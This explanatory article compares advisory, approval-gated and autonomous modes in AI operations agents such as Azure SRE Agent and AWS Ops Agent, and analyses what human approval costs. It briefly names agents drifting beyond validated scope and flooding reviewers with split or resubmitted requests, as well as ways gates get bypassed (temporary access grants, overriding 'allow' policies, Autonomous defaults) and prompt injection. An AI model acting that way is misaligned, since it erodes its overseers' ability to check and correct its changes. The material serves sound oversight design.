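# Choosing between human approval and autonomous execution in AI operations tools

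## What an AI operations tool does and who authorises its changes

An AI operations tool watches running computer systems, diagnoses faults in them, and proposes or makes changes to fix them. Its working part is an operations agent, an AI system (now usually a large language model) with access to logs, dashboards and deployment tools. Operations teams automated parts of this work long before language models, with scripts and fixed rules such as "if the disk fills up, delete the old logs". According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), the newer element is that one model can work across all these scattered tools and records, from the first query to the final change.

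An AI operations tool's steering mode determines who authorises its changes. In advisory mode, the agent recommends a change and a person carries it out. In approval-gated mode, the agent prepares the change and carries it out only after a person approves it. In autonomous mode, the agent carries out the change without asking for approval and reports it.

### One incident in three modes

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's engineers release a new version of the checkout service at 14:00. By 14:06, pages that used to load in a third of a second take four seconds, and a monitor raises an alert. The agent lists everything that changed in the past hour, compares response times before and after each change, and searches the logs. Only the 14:00 release fits the evidence. The logs show that the new code queries the database once for every item in a customer's basket, where the old code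 sent a single query. At 14:09 the agent proposes restoring the previous version.

The slowdown is an incident, an unplanned event that interrupts or degrades a service. The release that caused it was an infrastructure change, which is any action that alters a running system, such as a restart, added capacity, a configuration edit or a deletion. The proposed fix is a rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. A rollback is itself an infrastructure change and can go wrong like any other. If the 14:00 release also altered the layout of the database, the old code may not be able to read the new records, in which case the rollback would break the checkout, which is now only slow. The blast radius of a wrong change is how much of the system, and how many users, it can harm.

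Operations teams measure their performance by time to restore and change failure rate. Time to restore is the time from the start of an incident to recovery. Change failure rate is the share of changes that cause an incident or that engineers have to undo. If six of a team's 200 changes in a month fail in either way, its rate is 3%.

In advisory mode, the agent posts its diagnosis and recommendation at 14:09. The engineer on call sees the message at 14:20. She checks the evidence, opens the deployment tool, selects the previous version and starts the rollback at 14:25. After the diagnosis, nothing is fixed until she acts, and she has to carry out each step herself. She is also free to choose a different fix, such as switching off the one feature that sends the extra queries.

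In approval-gated mode, the agent writes the rollback command, and an approval gate holds it until someone approves or rejects it. The engineer still arrives at 14:20. She reads the evidence and the command and approves at 14:22, and the agent then runs the rollback and monitors the response times. Having the agent do the manual work saves only three of the sixteen minutes, because most of the delay was in reaching her.

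In autonomous mode, the rollback starts at 14:09 without waiting for a person, and the engineer reads about it afterwards. But if the database layout had changed, nobody would have had the chance to remember that before the tool restored the old code, and the engineer might first learn of the rollback from a second, worse alert.

### Ability, credentials and the duty to ask

People often confuse what an agent can do, what its credentials permit, and whether it must ask for approval. Its ability to do a task, such as finding a faulty release and writing a correct rollback command, depends on the model and the tools its builders have connected to it. Its credentials are the keys and access rights sent with its requests, and the most they allow is called its permission ceiling. Whether it must ask for approval is called its steering mode.

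An agent's capability, permissions and autonomy can each change independently. A better model makes the agent more capable but leaves its credentials unchanged. An agent in autonomous mode with read-only credentials cannot roll back anything, however good its diagnosis. An approval-gated agent with administrator credentials is more worrying, because only the gate prevents it from deleting the shop's entire database. If there is a way around the gate, only the agent's permissions limit the harm.

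Recent research on AI agents also separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), rank agents by the role left to the user, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes autonomy in this sense as a deliberate design decision rather than a property of capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for capability and another for the autonomy an owner allows. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each of five capability levels, but the owner may grant less. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A high score on one of these shows a buyer that the agent can fix faults, but not whether it will ask for approval first, which the buyer can usually configure.

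Security practitioners draw a similar division from studying failures. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks for language-model applications, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In the checkout example, excessive functionality would be a tool for deleting databases that the agent never needed, excessive permissions would be a credential that covers every service in the company, and excessive autonomy would be a missing approval step. The respective remedies are to remove the tool, narrow the credential and add an approval step. It matters less whether the agent invented a cause for the slowdown or obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in text it read, which is known as prompt injection. According to the security company Akamai, the 2026 edition gives this risk more prominence and names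 the same three excesses.

### The levels of automation

Advisory, approval-gated and autonomous mode are points on a longer scale that is much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated underwater machines, and its ten levels of automation became the reference for later work. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) prints a version drawn from Sheridan's writings. The table paraphrases that version and adds the checkout incident.

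| Level | What the machine does | The checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer finds the release and rolls it back herself |
| 2 | Offers every option | The agent lists restart, more capacity, rollback, feature off |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Rollback or feature off |
| 4 | Suggests one | Rollback (advisory mode) |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The rollback waits for approval (approval-gated mode) |
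| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless the person vetoes | The rollback starts in five minutes unless the engineer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent rolls back and reports (autonomous mode) |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The engineer must ask why the version changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The engineer may never get a report |
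| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The engineer has no part in the matter |

Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 4, since a person makes the change in all of them. Levels 8 to 10 go beyond the autonomous mode that operations teams need, because they weaken or remove the reporting of changes, and a team that does not know about a change will struggle to find a mistake in it.

### Consent and veto

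Level 6 lies between approval-gated and autonomous mode, where the agent acts unless someone objects in time. Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception, though many use the second name for any arrangement where the machine acts first and a person steps in if something looks wrong. The two levels may look almost alike on screen, with a proposed change and a pair of buttons, but they differ in what happens when nobody answers. If the engineer is asleep, level 5 leaves the checkout slow until she wakes, while level 6 rolls it back when the timer runs out, whether or not the rollback is safe. Anyone reading a product's settings should therefore check whether the tool drops or executes a change when a request goes unanswered.

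Airline pilots have experience of both. Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them for *Automation management strategies* (2000) and found a strong preference for management by consent, with control as the most common reason. The preference moved towards management by exception under high time pressure, under high workload and for less critical tasks. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point. The survey measured stated preferences, not which arrangement produces fewer accidents. Operations incidents also combine time pressure with high workload, but the affected system is often critical.

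A veto also demands more of the person holding it than it seems to. Dekker and Woods prepared working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions, then gave them simulated incidents to resolve together. The controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, when little had gone wrong, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions did not solve this problem, because its fixed thresholds typically triggered too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of the process, were unsure how their own actions would interfere with the machine's corrections, and frequently let problems escalate.

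Their distinction between an anomaly and an exception applies well to operations agents. An anomaly is odd behaviour in the process itself, here the slow checkout. An exception is a judgement that whoever is dealing with the anomaly is dealing with it badly. Ordinary monitoring will show the engineer that pages are slow, but to use her veto well she must decide within five minutes whether the rollback is a mistake, which is harder to judge.

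### Different modes inside one tool

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A single scale for the whole job would hide these differences. They also cautioned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

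An operations agent normally needs approval for some actions but not others. The agent at the online shop reads logs without asking, since an engineer who had to approve every query would be quicker running them herself. It also reaches a diagnosis without asking, but waits for approval before the rollback. Settings can also differ within the last function, so that the agent restarts a failed process on its own authority but needs approval to delete data. Whether a tool is autonomous therefore depends on the type of action, and a useful setting names the type it applies to. Even reading can cause harm, because logs may contain customers' details and a heavy query can slow the database under investigation.

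The five-level scale of Feng and colleagues has a similar mixture at its "approver" level, where the agent works alone until it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval. The user can specify in advance when the agent should ask. A tool at this level makes some changes autonomously and needs approval for others.

### A ladder for operations agents

Bilal and colleagues propose a four-rung ladder specific to this field. The lowest rung is a copilot that searches and summarises. The second is an analyst that runs diagnostic queries and weighs competing explanations but cannot make changes unsupervised. The third is a planner-executor, which drafts changes and can carry out a limited set of them. The highest is a closed-loop controller that continuously detects, repairs and verifies within a narrow range of permitted actions. The ladder separates tools for reading, proposing and executing,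 so an agent may be able to draft a configuration edit but not apply it.

The 1978 tradition divides the work between person and machine, while this ladder specifies tools, required evidence, checks that the agent cannot bypass, budgets, and arrangements for rollback and audit. These details are useful in practice because "Level 5" on the 1978 scale means that a person approves the rollback, but not that the agent has shown her any evidence or has a plan for recovery if the rollback fails. However, the ladder is less clear about when a person must approve a change, since human approval is only one of its possible checks, alongside automatic policy tests and staged release to a few users first. An agent on the third rung might wait for a human decision before every change or only some, so whoever sets the steering mode has to decide that separately.

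Published evidence is also thin towards the top of the ladder. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 evaluated operational systems: one copilot, seven analysts, five planner-executors, and none with broad, independently assured closed-loop control. None of the 13 evaluations tested the complete sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Some companies run agents that they describe only in engineering reports, or not at all, so the count is a better measure of public evidence than of what companies use.

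### What approval costs and what it may catch

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), an engineering report from Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a cloud network with over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. In its "AI-assisted" stage, people make every decision. Their review catches the AI's errors before execution, but waiting for approval makes this stage slower than fixed rules on familiar faults, and engineers start to ignore the system if it recommends too much. In the autonomous stage, the agent acts without approval for each action, and the safeguards are limits on its authority and blast radius, and automatic rollback. The characteristic failure of this stage is that the agent gradually takes actions beyond the scope that anyone has validated.

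Average resolution time fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes for incidents that the agents resolved alone, and Malik reports that the agents' actions caused no incidents in the two most serious classes. The drop does not show how much time human approval adds, because the 10.2-hour average comes from an earlier period of scripts and fixed rules, and the 5-minute average covers only incidents that qualified for autonomous handling.

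According to the same report, the system's recommendations were right 94% of the time during the assisted stage. If each of the 3,000 daily incidents produced one recommendation, about 180 a day would be wrong, though many of those might do no harm. Reading all 3,000 at a minute each would take engineers 50 hours a day, and incidents would stay open while they waited for review. Requiring approval means engineers must review every proposal, good or bad, to have a chance to stop the bad ones. Autonomous execution avoids the review time and the delay, but errors reach the running system before anyone has seen them.

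## The modes and defaults of current products

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each sell an operations agent to customers of their cloud platforms. Microsoft lets customers choose an approval-gated or autonomous mode for each kind of task. AWS's agent had no built-in way to change a customer's infrastructure until August 2026, and it now needs a person's approval for every change. Buyers of either product need to know details that the setting's name leaves out, such as which actions require approval and which of several defaults applies.

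### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It has two "run modes", Review and Autonomous. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and the user clicks one button to approve it or another to deny it. Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives the example of a production web service slowed by a shortage of memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for approval. Microsoft's example of Autonomous mode is restarting a staging copy, a version for testing that customers never see.

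Only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve a change. In the checkout incident, the engineer who arrives at 14:20 would need that role or have to find a colleague who has it. If a team gives the role to very few people, it will sometimes wait longer for an approval than for a diagnosis.

The default mode depends on the setting. A new agent starts in Review mode, but customers also set a mode for each scheduled task and each incident response plan, which specifies how the agent handles a certain kind of alert. In its June 2026 documentation, Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for both, and the agent-wide mode applies only where a task or plan has no mode of its own. An administrator could therefore create an agent, see "Review" on its settings page, add a response plan for checkout alerts without changing the plan's autonomy setting, and end up with an agent that rolls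 back production releases without asking for approval.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for staging incidents, daily health checks and cost reports. A customer who accepts the default for a production response plan is therefore going against Microsoft's advice, probably without noticing. *Run Modes*, a newer version of the same guide, keeps both the defaults and the recommendations.

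The newer guide adds a rule that an ordinary user who creates a scheduled task through the agent's API cannot give it more autonomy than the agent-wide mode allows, though an administrator can. The agent checks this limit only when the task is created, and later runs use the task's existing mode. An administrator who switches the whole agent from Autonomous to Review should therefore also check each existing task.

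In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for Azure infrastructure operations, including commands to Azure's resource manager and to Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of machines. It can still send an email, post to Microsoft Teams or query an outside data source without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the response plan. In the checkout incident, the agent would need approval for the rollback but not for a company-wide email blaming the wrong team, which couldn't be undone once sent.

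Customers who want controls on these other actions have to add them. Tool access policies allow, deny or require approval for a tool, and hooks run a safety check before or after a tool call. A policy that matches an action overrides the run mode, so an "allow" rule could presumably let through a command that Review would otherwise have held. Anyone auditing an agent would therefore need to read its tool policies as well as its modes.

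The agent also stops, regardless of its mode, when it lacks permission for an action. It then asks a user for temporary access and acts on that user's behalf. Microsoft lists the combinations of permission and mode separately for reading and for making changes, but gives only two of the four for changes. The table below fills in the other two from Microsoft's general descriptions and marks them with an asterisk.

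| Agent has permission? | Mode | To read something | To change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Review | Reads without asking | Asks for approval, then uses its own permissions |
| Yes | Autonomous | Reads without asking | Makes the change and reports it* |
| No | Review | Asks a user for temporary access | Asks a user for temporary access* |
| No | Autonomous | Asks a user for temporary access | Asks a user for temporary access |

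As the bottom row shows, the agent still waits for a person in Autonomous mode if it lacks the right permissions, which may surprise a team that chose the mode to get faster repairs at night. The prompts for temporary access also weaken the permission ceiling, because a user with broad rights can answer one and lend those rights to the agent for a single action. Even an agent with read-only credentials can make changes this way.

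### AWS Ops Agent

AWS sold its operations agent as AWS DevOps Agent until December 2026, when it announced AWS Ops Agent as the next version, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Much of the documentation uses the old name.

In June 2026 the agent was still close to a purely advisory tool. AWS explained in its security guide that the agent's built-in tools could not change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. This restriction held even if a customer gave the agent's role broader permissions, and AWS presented it as a protection against prompt injection through the logs and resource labels that the agent reads. However, customers could connect their own tools, and AWS could only advise them to choose read-only ones.

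AWS then added, in stages, the ability to make changes. From 27 July, according to AWS's *What's new*, the agent showed its proposed fixes inside the investigation, where an engineer could refine each one before applying it. On 25 August AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only directed actions are on by default, but those that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them.

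Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, went through the set-up three days later and quoted AWS's own guide to it at length. An administrator first registers a role for each AWS account, which sets the permission ceiling, and then switches on agent actions in the settings. After that, a change goes through four steps:

1. The operator asks the agent to carry out a fix, for example from the mitigation plan that it wrote at the end of an investigation.
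2. The agent pauses and requests approval for the operation it wants to run.
3. If the operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials with a "session policy", which permits only the approved operation on the approved resources.
4. The agent runs the operation, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, attributes it to the person who approved it.

The temporary credentials permit an action only if the role and the session policy both allow it. If the role permits almost anything but the operator has approved only one new network route, the agent can create that route and nothing else. A planted instruction to change a database at the same time would fail for lack of permission. This improves on a gate that pauses the agent but leaves it with broad credentials throughout.

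AWS's ready-made permissions policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows every action on every resource, except most actions in the services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. Takayama found this rather broad compared with AWS's careful limits on reading. AWS says the agent never operates with the role's full permissions, because the session policy narrows every set of credentials. But AWS's software writes the session policy, while the customer can write and inspect the role. An operation outside the role fails even after approval, so a customer who replaces the ready-made permissions with a shorter list gains a limit that still holds if the session policy fails to narrow the credentials correctly.

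The agent also refuses some operations even if the role permits them and the operator approves them. It will not delete resources such as virtual machines, storage buckets or database tables, because AWS wants people to do that themselves with their own credentials. It will not alter permissions boundaries, which are among the controls that constrain it. It also will not pass a role to another service, for example by starting a virtual machine with a role attached, because the new machine might then be able to do things the agent cannot. *Run Modes* has no comparable list for Azure SRE Agent, although a customer can write "deny" rules for individual tools.

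These refusals protect the customer from bad approvals as well as bad proposals. If an engineer approves a deletion at 3 a.m. because the explanation sounded convincing, the agent still refuses to carry it out. The drawback is that she must do legitimate deletions by hand, even urgent ones, such as removing files that have filled a disk, if AWS's rule covers files.

The agent can also request credentials only for actions on AWS's list of supported actions, a restriction that is harder to predict. Takayama tested this on two faults from an AWS demonstration system. The first was a deleted firewall rule that had let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included restoring the rule, but it could not carry out that step because the action was not on AWS's list, even though the role allowed it. The second was a missing route in a network connection. This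 time the agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

Two demonstrations by one user are weak evidence of the agent's reliability, and AWS may have lengthened the list since August. They do show that an agent can carry out one fix after approval but only advise on the next, and that an operator may discover this during an incident. A team that relies on the agent for a particular repair should test that repair in advance.

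According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, the service records a decision as approved or rejected, along with the text of the button that the person pressed. The sample button texts are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". The page does not define "broader", so it is worth asking AWS what that option covers. If one press can approve a whole group of operations, the promise that credentials cover only what the operator approved protects less, and an approver should know how large that group is.

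According to its *Document history*, AWS expanded the agent's directed actions on 20 November in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty, which are services for storing code, tracking work and alerting engineers. On 2 December, AWS published instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, completing some steps by hand, stopping partway and rolling back.

In its current product description, AWS promises that the agent will propose the exact operation, target and rollback steps, and will run nothing before approval. The agent then checks that the action is safe to apply, runs it, and confirms that the problem has gone. These steps cover nearly all of the full sequence, which none of the 13 evaluations collected by Bilal and colleagues had tested. The description gives no figures for how often the safety check stops a harmful change or how often the rollback works.

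### A pull request as the gate

An operations agent can request approval through a pull request instead of a button in the operations tool. A pull request is a proposed edit to a shared code repository that colleagues can inspect line by line before accepting. Software teams already use pull requests to review changes.

AWS has published a demonstration in which an automatic pipeline passes DevOps Agent's completed analysis of an incident to Kiro CLI, an AWS coding agent running unattended. Kiro edits the code and opens a pull request. A person reviews it, and approval triggers deployment. AWS describes that approval as the only human step.

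The reviewer of a pull request sees the exact difference between the old and new text, along with the results of any automated tests the team already runs, and will often be a developer who knows the service rather than an administrator of the operations tool. In the checkout incident, Kiro could propose a fix that replaces the repeated database queries with a single one, whereas the rollback would only have removed the new version. But someone would have to read new code carefully while customers waited for their pages to load, so a team might prefer to roll back first and use the pull request for the lasting fix.

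Pull request approval also covers only changes that go through the repository. Restarting a stuck process changes no code, so it produces no pull request, and an agent with separate restart credentials could do it without review. Because approval starts the deployment, the reviewer is authorising an infrastructure change, even if the screen looks like an ordinary code review.

Two products can both advertise human approval but require it for almost entirely different actions. AWS FinOps Agent, a preview product, analyses cloud spending. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it reads cost data without approval and has three actions that affect other systems: creating an issue in Jira, which teams use to track work, commenting on an issue, and posting a message in Slack. Whether one of these needs approval depends on the action and how it was started. Posting a message may therefore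 need approval in AWS FinOps Agent, while Azure's Review mode allows messages without it.

The table compares the four designs as of early December 2026.

| Tool | Default | What needs approval | Who approves | What lies outside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Review for a new agent, but Autonomous for response plans and scheduled tasks | In Review mode, Azure infrastructure operations | An SRE Agent Administrator | Emails, Teams posts and outside queries proceed unless the customer adds a rule |
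| AWS Ops Agent | Reading on, changes off | Every change | The operator | Reading proceeds; the agent refuses deletions, changes to permissions boundaries and passing of roles, even with approval |
| AWS demonstration with Kiro CLI | None, since the customer builds the pipeline | The code edit, and with it the deployment | Whoever reviews the pull request | Diagnosis and code writing proceed; changes that bypass the repository never reach the gate |
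| AWS FinOps Agent (preview) | Reading proceeds without approval | Jira and Slack actions, depending on the action and how it started | A user, where the action needs approval | Queries about costs and recommendations proceed |

The "Default" column is the least useful one for judging risk. AWS Ops Agent requires approval every time even with changes switched on, while an Azure response plan left on its default acts without approval if the agent has the permissions it needs.

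### How far organisations let tools act

A May 2026 survey gives some idea of which modes customers use. Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCUBE Research, asked 330 IT professionals about the use of AI in networking decisions. According to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026), 60% used recommendations with manually triggered automation, 28.5% used autonomous actions, 10% used recommendations only, and 1.2% used alerts only. The 60% answer is closest to approval-gated mode, since a person starts the change and a machine carries it out. It may also include engineers who read a recommendation and then run their own script, which is closer to advisory mode.

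Laliberte had asked the question several times before and usually found about 20% using AI for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. In 2026, the two recommendation answers together made up 70%. On these figures, alerts-only use has almost vanished, and its share has gone fairly evenly to recommendations and autonomy. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 results have four categories rather than three, and different people may have answered. Even if the 330 were a random sample of the industry, the 28.5% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

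A larger problem is that the survey puts each organisation in one category, although organisations require approval for some types of action and not others. A company that lets an agent restart a spare switch on its own and a company that lets one reroute all its traffic could both report autonomous actions. The share of changes that run without approval could therefore be much lower or higher than 28.5%. The figure also doesn't measure how those changes turned out, and practice in networking may not apply to databases or payment systems.

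The survey is better evidence of what holds organisations back. In it, 59.7% of respondents chose "trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology" as the biggest barrier to autonomous action. That answer combines people who have tried the tools and distrust them with people who have not had time to test them. Better tools might persuade the first group, while the second mainly needs a trial.

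TechTarget also cites a May survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America by Omdia, a research firm that belongs to the same company. 81% said they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents in IT operations, compared with 62% for data analytics. These figures measure interest in agents rather than their autonomy, since a firm that plans to try an advisory tool counts the same as one whose agents already change production systems.

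Companies' own accounts can be just as unclear about whether people approve an agent's actions. Delta Air Lines' chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, said at re:Invent that the airline's AI agents work under human supervision and that the airline can cut off an agent's traffic within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat. "Supervision" could mean approving each action or watching a dashboard while the agent acts. Counts of the changes that ran with and without approval, broken down by type, would show how much the agents do on their own, and an organisation with good audit logs can produce these counts for its own tools.

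## Working out what human approval costs

A log that counts approved changes can also show the burden of approval if it records when the agent made each proposal, when someone opened it and when that person decided. Approval takes the reviewer's time and interrupts her other work. Requests wait before anyone looks at them, and an outage continues to do harm in the meantime. Some changes never happen because asking for approval is too much trouble.

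The table applies these costs to the checkout incident in approval-gated mode, assuming that the slowdown costs the shop $50 a minute in abandoned orders. The agent proposed the rollback at 14:09, and the engineer opened the request at 14:20 and approved it at 14:22.

| Cost | What to record | The checkout rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | Minutes from opening the request to deciding | 2 minutes |
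| Interruption | What the reviewer was doing, and when she got back to it | Perhaps 20 minutes of broken attention |
| Wait | Minutes from the proposal to someone opening it | 11 minutes |
| Continuing harm | Loss per minute, times wait plus review | 13 × $50 = $650 |
| Changes never made | Requests that expire, known faults nobody fixes | None here |

The harm continues during the wait, so a team should count the cost of those minutes only once. At $100 an hour, the engineer's two minutes cost about $3, which is small compared with the $650. For a change that can wait, such as shrinking an oversized server, the delay adds only a little extra rent, and the reviewer's time is most of the cost.

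### The reviewer's time and attention

The closest measurements of reviewing time come from code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. That is elapsed time rather than minutes of work, and the AI may have worked on harder changes.

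The evidence on whether AI-generated changes need more rounds of review is mixed. He et al. found no difference, but a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

Counting minutes also leaves out how tiring the work is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Reviewers of infrastructure changes face a similar problem because they have to reconstruct why the agent chose a command.

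An approval request also interrupts other work. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks (*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, 2007). After an instant message, people took an average of 8 minutes to return to any of the programs they had left, and those who responded at once needed another 11 minutes to get back to where they had been. For email, the two averages were about 9.5 and 16.5 minutes. A two-minute approval that arrives by chat could therefore disrupt about 19 minutes of work, and a team handling 40 such requests a week could lose more than 12 hours.

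That estimate is an upper limit because people did other useful things while they were away, such as answering more email. The times also varied so widely that the standard deviations exceeded the averages. The study is nearly 20 years old, although researchers still rely on this kind of finding. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, cites evidence that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert, and that they finish interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort, which a timesheet would not record.

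An interruption counts against human approval only if autonomous mode would have avoided it. If the monitor has already paged an engineer about the slow checkout, the agent's request to approve a rollback disrupts her little further, because it is part of the task she is already doing. A request to resize a server is much more disruptive if it arrives while she is writing code. Research summarised in *Counting the Wait* (2026) found that interruptions disrupt people less at natural breaks between tasks, so a tool could hold non-urgent requests and present them together after lunch.

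### The wait before anyone looks

In March 2025, the software company incident.io published *What does good incident management look like?*, which draws on more than 100,000 of its customers' incidents. Across companies, the median delay between the first alert and the first message from a person in the incident's chat channel was four to five minutes. The delay was nearly twice as long overnight and tended to be longer at larger organisations. These companies had all bought an incident-management product, so others may be slower. The figure also doesn't account for people who start work without posting a message.

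Approval adds less than this to an incident if the monitor pages a person at the same moment as it starts the agent. In the checkout incident, the proposal came three minutes after the alert, so an engineer who arrived after four and a half minutes would have delayed the rollback by only a minute and a half, plus the time to read the proposal. At night, an engineer who arrived after nine minutes would have delayed it by six minutes, plus reading time. If the tool pages nobody until the agent has a proposal, approval adds the whole response time, which a team can avoid by changing its alert settings.

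Averages don't show which requests people miss. incident.io advises companies to keep the share of pages that the first person on call misses below 20%, but a team just under that limit would still have nearly one page in five waiting for a backup. People also miss requests at their desks. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 14 developers who run several coding agents at once described not noticing when an agent had stalled or needed their input.

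The two-minute review in the checkout example also assumes that the engineer accepts the agent's evidence. If she repeats the diagnosis, she will need much longer. According to incident.io, a good time for people to establish that an incident is real is 15 minutes from the alert, or 20 at a large company.

Code review offers more data on delay, but a short delay may mean that nobody checked the change. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests went through within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public repositories merged faster than people's in every month it covered, but that a smaller share of them received any review.

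A long delay may not mean careful checking either. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their reviews took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, while the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Requests probably spent longer in a queue and less time under inspection. Separating queue time from inspection time requires a record of when the reviewer opened each request, as well as when it was proposed and decided.

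### What the delay costs during an outage

In a survey by PagerDuty (2026) of 1,000 business leaders, IT decision-makers and senior developers, 68% said their organisation lost more than $300,000 an hour during IT incidents, and 8% said it lost more than $1 million. At $300,000 an hour, the 13 minutes between proposal and approval in the checkout incident would cost $65,000. But PagerDuty sells incident-response software, the figures are respondents' own estimates, and most faults cost much less than the ones executives remember. A team will get a better estimate from its own sales records by comparing orders during past slowdowns with orders at the same hour on normal days, then subtracting the orders that customers came back to place later.

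The approval wait also matters more when everything else takes less time. According to research cited in *TSG Suggester* (2026), most of the time engineers take to mitigate a cloud incident is spent on diagnosis rather than the fix. If people need three hours to find a fault, a ten-minute wait for approval makes up about 5% of the total. If an agent finds the same fault in three minutes, the same wait makes up 77%. Approval will look like a growing obstacle as agents improve, even if people respond as fast as before.

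Long repair times are therefore poor evidence against approval. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports that in one AI service, the 75th-percentile time to mitigate an incident rose from about 32 hours in April 2025 to about 49 in May, and attributes the rise to manual interventions. But manual intervention includes writing and applying an urgent fix, and an agent that could do that work and then wait ten minutes for approval would still have saved most of the time.

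### Why waits grow faster than workload

Suppose requests arrive at random and one engineer reviews them all, taking an average of 5 minutes on each. At 6 requests an hour, she is busy half the time, and the average request waits 5 minutes before she starts on it. If requests rise by 80%, to 10.8 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait grows ninefold, to 45 minutes.

The formula for the average wait is

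W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average review time and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. To find ρ, multiply the number of requests per minute, λ, by s.

The formula follows from two facts. A new request has to wait for every request ahead of it, including the one under review, so if there are L of them on average, W = L × s. By Little's law, the average number of requests present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays, so L = λ × (W + s). Combining these gives W = ρ × (W + s), and solving for W gives the formula. At 6 requests an hour, W = 5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 5 minutes. At 10.8 requests an hour, W = 5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 45 minutes.

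| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait rises so steeply because the reviewer can clear a backlog only in the time left after reviewing new requests. When 6 requests arrive an hour, she has 30 minutes left in each hour, so she clears a 30-minute backlog in about an hour. At 10.8 an hour, she has only 6 minutes left and needs about five hours.

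The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that a single reviewer takes requests in order, is always available and does nothing else, that nobody withdraws a request, and that these conditions have lasted long enough for the average wait to settle. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would halve, to 2.5 and 22.5 minutes. Most other departures from the assumptions lengthen the waits. Requests arrive in bursts, because one failed database can set off alerts in ten services, and a real reviewer is sometimes asleep or in meetings.

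An agent can overload this queue by requesting approval more often. At 6 requests an hour and five minutes each, the reviewer is busy half the time. If the agent splits each repair into two requests that still take five minutes each, she receives 12 an hour and never catches up. Splitting repairs doesn't overload her if the smaller requests are also quicker to review. If each takes two and a half minutes, she is still busy half the time and each request waits about two and a half minutes, but she is interrupted twice as often. An agent that resubmits a slightly altered proposal after every rejection also adds requests to the queue.

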